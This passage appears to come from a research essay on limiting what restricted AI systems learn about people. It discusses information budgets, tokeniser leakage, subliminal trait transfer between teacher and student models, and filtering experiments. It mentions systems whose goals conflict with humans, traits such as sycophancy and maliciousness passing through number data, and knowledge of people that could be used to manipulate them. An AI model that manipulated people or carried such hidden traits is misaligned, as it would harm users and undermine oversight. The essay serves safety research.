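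They also want little mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences, to limit the harm from programming errors. Their toy example is a sign error that makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective, which would be much worse if the objective concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles.

Kumar and Garrabrant expect such a system to get some information about humans. A transport system is for human passengers, so even stating the task reveals something about them. Audits reveal more, because rejecting flawed designs and debugging the system favours versions whose flaws the engineers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training directly on a model of human approval. Each accept-or-reject verdict provides at most one bit, so a hundred rounds of auditing provide at most 100 bits.

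Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside these subjects. Hubinger believes such a system could bring huge benefits by solving problems such as protein folding, but he also sees several weaknesses. A model that reasons only about these subjects could still build another model that reasons about more. The system couldn't help align later AI systems, because its safety depends on not reasoning about people. He also thinks it likely that the best STEM systems would, in the limit, still have goals that conflict with those of humans.

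The two proposals set different conditions. A system that has learned the reviewer's limit of 80 characters per line could pass Hubinger's inspection, because the limit is a fact about code. But it is also a fact about the reviewer, so it counts towards the mutual information.

### A ceiling on errors and a floor on evidence

Every version of Solomonoff's bound is an upper limit. If a human habit has a 100-bit program, an ideal learner of labels makes at most about 100 wrong guesses while learning it, but it may make only three. Likewise, the eight million bits in the private letters example don't imply that the ideal inferrer must read that much before it knows anything useful about the writers.

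A designer who wants a system to stay ignorant about people needs a lower bound on the evidence required, meaning a proof that no reader could answer a given question about them from the data alone. Every predictor fails on some sequences, but that doesn't provide such a proof, because there is no reason to think human behaviour is one of those sequences for a restricted system.

The weak guarantees for environments that were rare in training also don't set a minimum on how much evidence a network needs to learn about people, since they mean only that it might fail to learn. Limits on computation can stop a network from learning patterns hidden by encryption, but people's habits aren't encrypted, so these limits don't set a minimum either.

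Only a limit on the information in the data applies to every reader, including the ideal inferrer. Fano's inequality converts such a limit into a minimum chance of error. No theorem about prediction error can supply the limit, which has to come from knowledge of how the data arose.

### An information budget

Suppose the training data contain $10^{12}$ tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. Suppose also that each token carries, on average, a millionth of a bit about the people who made the data, beyond what the earlier tokens revealed. That totals $10^6$ bits. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely alternatives takes about 10 bits, so the data could in principle settle 100,000 separate facts of that size.

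A millionth of a bit is very little information. Suppose programmers choose between two equivalent ways of writing an expression, and a yes-or-no fact about them shifts the odds from 50–50 to 50.06–49.94. Each choice then carries about a millionth of a bit about that fact, and the shift is too small for anyone to notice by reading the files.

| Average leak per token, in bits | Total over $10^{12}$ tokens | Equivalent shift in a 50–50 choice, in percentage points | Ten-bit facts the total could settle |
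|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 bits | 0.06 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1,000 bits | 0.002 | 100 |
| $4\times10^{-12}$ | 4 bits | 0.0001 | less than one |

The last row shows how small the leak would have to be to protect a single fact. If a fact has 1,000 equally likely alternatives and the data carry no more than about 4 bits about it, then by Fano's inequality a reader will guess wrong at least half the time. If all the leaked information concerned that fact, the leak would have to stay below four trillionths of a bit per token.

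The total information leaked would usually be less than the sum of token-by-token measurements, because files repeat one another. In the extreme case, leaks that add up to a million bits when measured separately all concern the same ten-bit fact, and the reader gains only ten bits. The total can also be higher than the sum, because files can reveal more together than separately.

A limit of a million bits keeps large bodies of knowledge out of the system's reach. If a detailed model of human behaviour took a hundred million bits beyond what follows from general principles, the data could supply at most 1% of those bits. But the limit doesn't determine which 1%, and a small part could be enough to manipulate people.

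### What a filter does not measure

To calculate the budget in practice, the makers would first have to list the facts they want to keep from the system, along with the alternatives to each fact and their prior odds. They would then have to measure how much information about each fact the system could get from all the data together, from its design, and from its later use.

Tests alone can only give a minimum for how much the files leak, but the makers need a maximum. If a test model can guess a fact from the files, the information is there, but if it fails, it may just be too weak. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a similar problem with its attempts to extract knowledge filtered out of a model's training data, because a different attack might have extracted more.

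If a system's makers know exactly how its training data was generated, they can put an upper limit on how much information the data contains about people. Suppose a 10,000-bit program generates all the data, using only random numbers that have nothing to do with people. The data then can't contain more than 10,000 bits of information about people, however many tokens the program prints. This supports the suggestion in *Thoughts on Human Models* that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video.

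A filter that removes explicit mentions of people checks what each passage is about, but the leak depends on how the data would have differed if the people had been different. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of whole-number sequences that mathematicians consider worth recording, illustrates this. In *Sloane's Gap*, Gauvrit, Delahaye and Zenil (2011) counted how often each number occurs in the encyclopedia's data file, which contains only numbers. The counts fall as the numbers grow, roughly as Solomonoff's theory would suggest, but they split into two bands with a visible gap between them.

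Between 301 and 10,000, the upper band contains 18.2% of all numbers, but 99.7% of the primes and 95.2% of the squares. Gauvrit and colleagues generated eight million values from random formulas and found the same general decline but no gap. They attribute the gap to the interests of mathematicians. Primes might interest mathematicians of any species, so their place in the upper band isn't strong evidence about humans in particular. But the band also contains numbers such as 1111, 2222 and 3333, which stand out only to someone who counts in tens, and a filter that looks for names and pronouns would keep the whole file.

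Exam questions can reveal their writers' habits too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used four-choice biology test, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Choices made before training

People also affect a system through its design. Their design choices, like the choice of reference machine, influence what the system expects before it reads any files.

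One such choice is the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, so the order of the merges depends on the text used to build the tokeniser. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this order to infer the composition of that text. In the tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge was a semicolon followed by a new line, which suggests that the text contained a lot of code. They estimated that 39% of that tokeniser's training text was not in English, and that 63% of the text for GPT-3.5's tokeniser was code.

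*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) tests whether a tokeniser can be used to tell that a particular dataset was in its training text. The best evidence came from rare strings, which become tokens only if they appear often in some dataset. Deleting the rare tokens weakened this evidence, but the tokeniser then broke the affected strings into unusual fragments, which could be a new clue.

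A researcher with the vocabulary file can learn much more from it than the network can. The network receives each token as an arbitrary number, and receives only the tokens that appear in its training data. A system that can run code might open the file, though. The makers can avoid the problem by building the tokeniser from the technical data alone, or by using single bytes as tokens.

The choice of architecture probably leaks less. If engineers try 1,000 designs on ordinary text and keep the best one, the choice carries at most 10 bits. The choice of tasks can carry more. There are about $2^{4700}$ ways to choose 1,000 problems from 10,000, so the selection could carry up to about 4,700 bits, although most of those bits would probably concern the problems themselves.

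*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that selecting from existing answers, without writing new ones, can convey a trait. The researchers took pairs of better and worse answers and measured how much an instruction to be extremely sycophantic increased a model's preference for the better answer in each pair. Training on only the pairs with the largest increases made other models more sycophantic than training on a random selection did. But those models had already learned from human text what flattery looks like, so the selection only had to strengthen a familiar behaviour.

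### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported, in a paper published in *Nature* in 2026, that a language model can pass a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They called this effect *subliminal learning*. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes the main experiment, in which the researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of whole numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal. Number sequences from teachers that gave malicious answers also made students more likely to give such answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect appeared only when teacher and student were very similar, such as when both came from the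 same base model.

The effect also depends on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favored wolves. With one setting, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training examples, but in only 12.9% with no such instruction, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on.

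Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights of a small model. They also found it between unrelated models, though it was much weaker. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs, in percentage points |
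|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same design, different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in one model family and 5% to 36% in another. An ideal inferrer could use these frequencies to learn about the teacher if it knew how a preference for bears skews a model's choice of numbers. A student built from the same base model as the teacher has something like that knowledge in its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation with the finding that the internal direction representing a trait in one model helps to predict that model's own outputs more reliably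 than another model's.

In practice, what a system learns from data therefore depends on the system as well as on the data. According to Cloud et al., even the model that generated the numbers can't identify which ones are associated with the trait better than chance.

Technical material can also pass traits from a teacher model to a student model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested this with chemical symbols, worked solutions to mathematics problems and Python code, always using a teacher and student from the same base model. The transfer was imprecise, and the student often gained more of a related trait than of the teacher's own.

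These results show that removing every mention of a trait from the data may not remove the evidence for it. This matters if the makers of a restricted system use a general language model to write its proofs or code, because that model learned from people. However, all the students in these experiments had already been trained on large amounts of human text, so they had a concept of an owl or a wolf before they were trained on the numbers. The results don't show that a system without that background could learn what an owl is from a list of numbers.

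A network that starts from random weights and trains only on the text of those proofs should pick up little of the teacher's preferences. Training a network to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token is riskier. With that method, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the transfer depended on the probabilities of animal names, even though no animal names appeared in the training text.

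### Facts pieced together from hints

Models can also combine evidence from many separate training examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues gave five famous cities meaningless names such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on noisy distances and directions between these cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with 5,045 examples for each renamed city. No example gave the real name, but the trained models often answered correctly when asked which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, and they consistently did better than the baseline.

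The researchers used far more data than an ideal inferrer would need, since three accurate distances are enough to locate a point on the globe, but they had not tried to keep the number of examples small. They also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

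Later work suggests that models also learn about their sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, and explains that the models inferred which sources to trust. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave across topics as if they lived in that century.

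These inferences depend on background knowledge. GPT-3.5 could name the food in City 50337 because it had already read about Paris. A restricted system with the same distances could work out the cities' relative positions, but not what people there eat. It could likewise infer from old-fashioned notation that some files belong together, but not what life was like when people wrote them. The experiments are stronger evidence about a system whose filter misses some human text, because a little background could let it use many scattered hints.

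### Models trained on filtered data

Filtering experiments come closer to what the makers of a restricted system would do. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stronger filter used a list of terms to remove 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The models scored at chance on the harder version of a test of this knowledge, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

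But the filtered models answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so they lacked the facts but could still use them when given them. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, information about people would be hard to filter out, because nearly everything people write contains some of it. A filter might remove family life from the data but leave evidence of the writers' working habits in almost every file.

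Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training data either as whole documents or as single tokens. They measured the effect by how much computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about one thirtieth as much computation for document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth for token filtering. The gap grew with model size, but unfiltered models also improve with size, so this doesn't show that larger filtered models predict medical text worse than smaller ones. Rathi and Radford also recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in supposedly English documents.

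Another method makes relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated training on filtered data with weight updates that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model's performance, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone. This raises the amount of evidence that one kind of training needs, but it doesn't set a minimum for every learner. The method also uses the unwanted text during training, so the final weights depend on it. The makers of a restricted system would therefore have to use human data to make the system worse at learning about humans.

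These experiments show how to remove one subject, but all the filtered models still read a great deal of ordinary human writing, so the results don't show how little a system would know about people if it had never read about them. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) is closer to that case. It trained small networks from scratch on data generated through self-play, without any human data. Networks trained on data from later stages of self-play were better at predicting real text, images and sound, none of which had been in their training.

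The improvement probably came from a general skill at finding patterns, because people could have influenced the data only through the design of the system. A restricted system could therefore know almost nothing about humans and still learn quickly from the first letter or chat log a user gives it.
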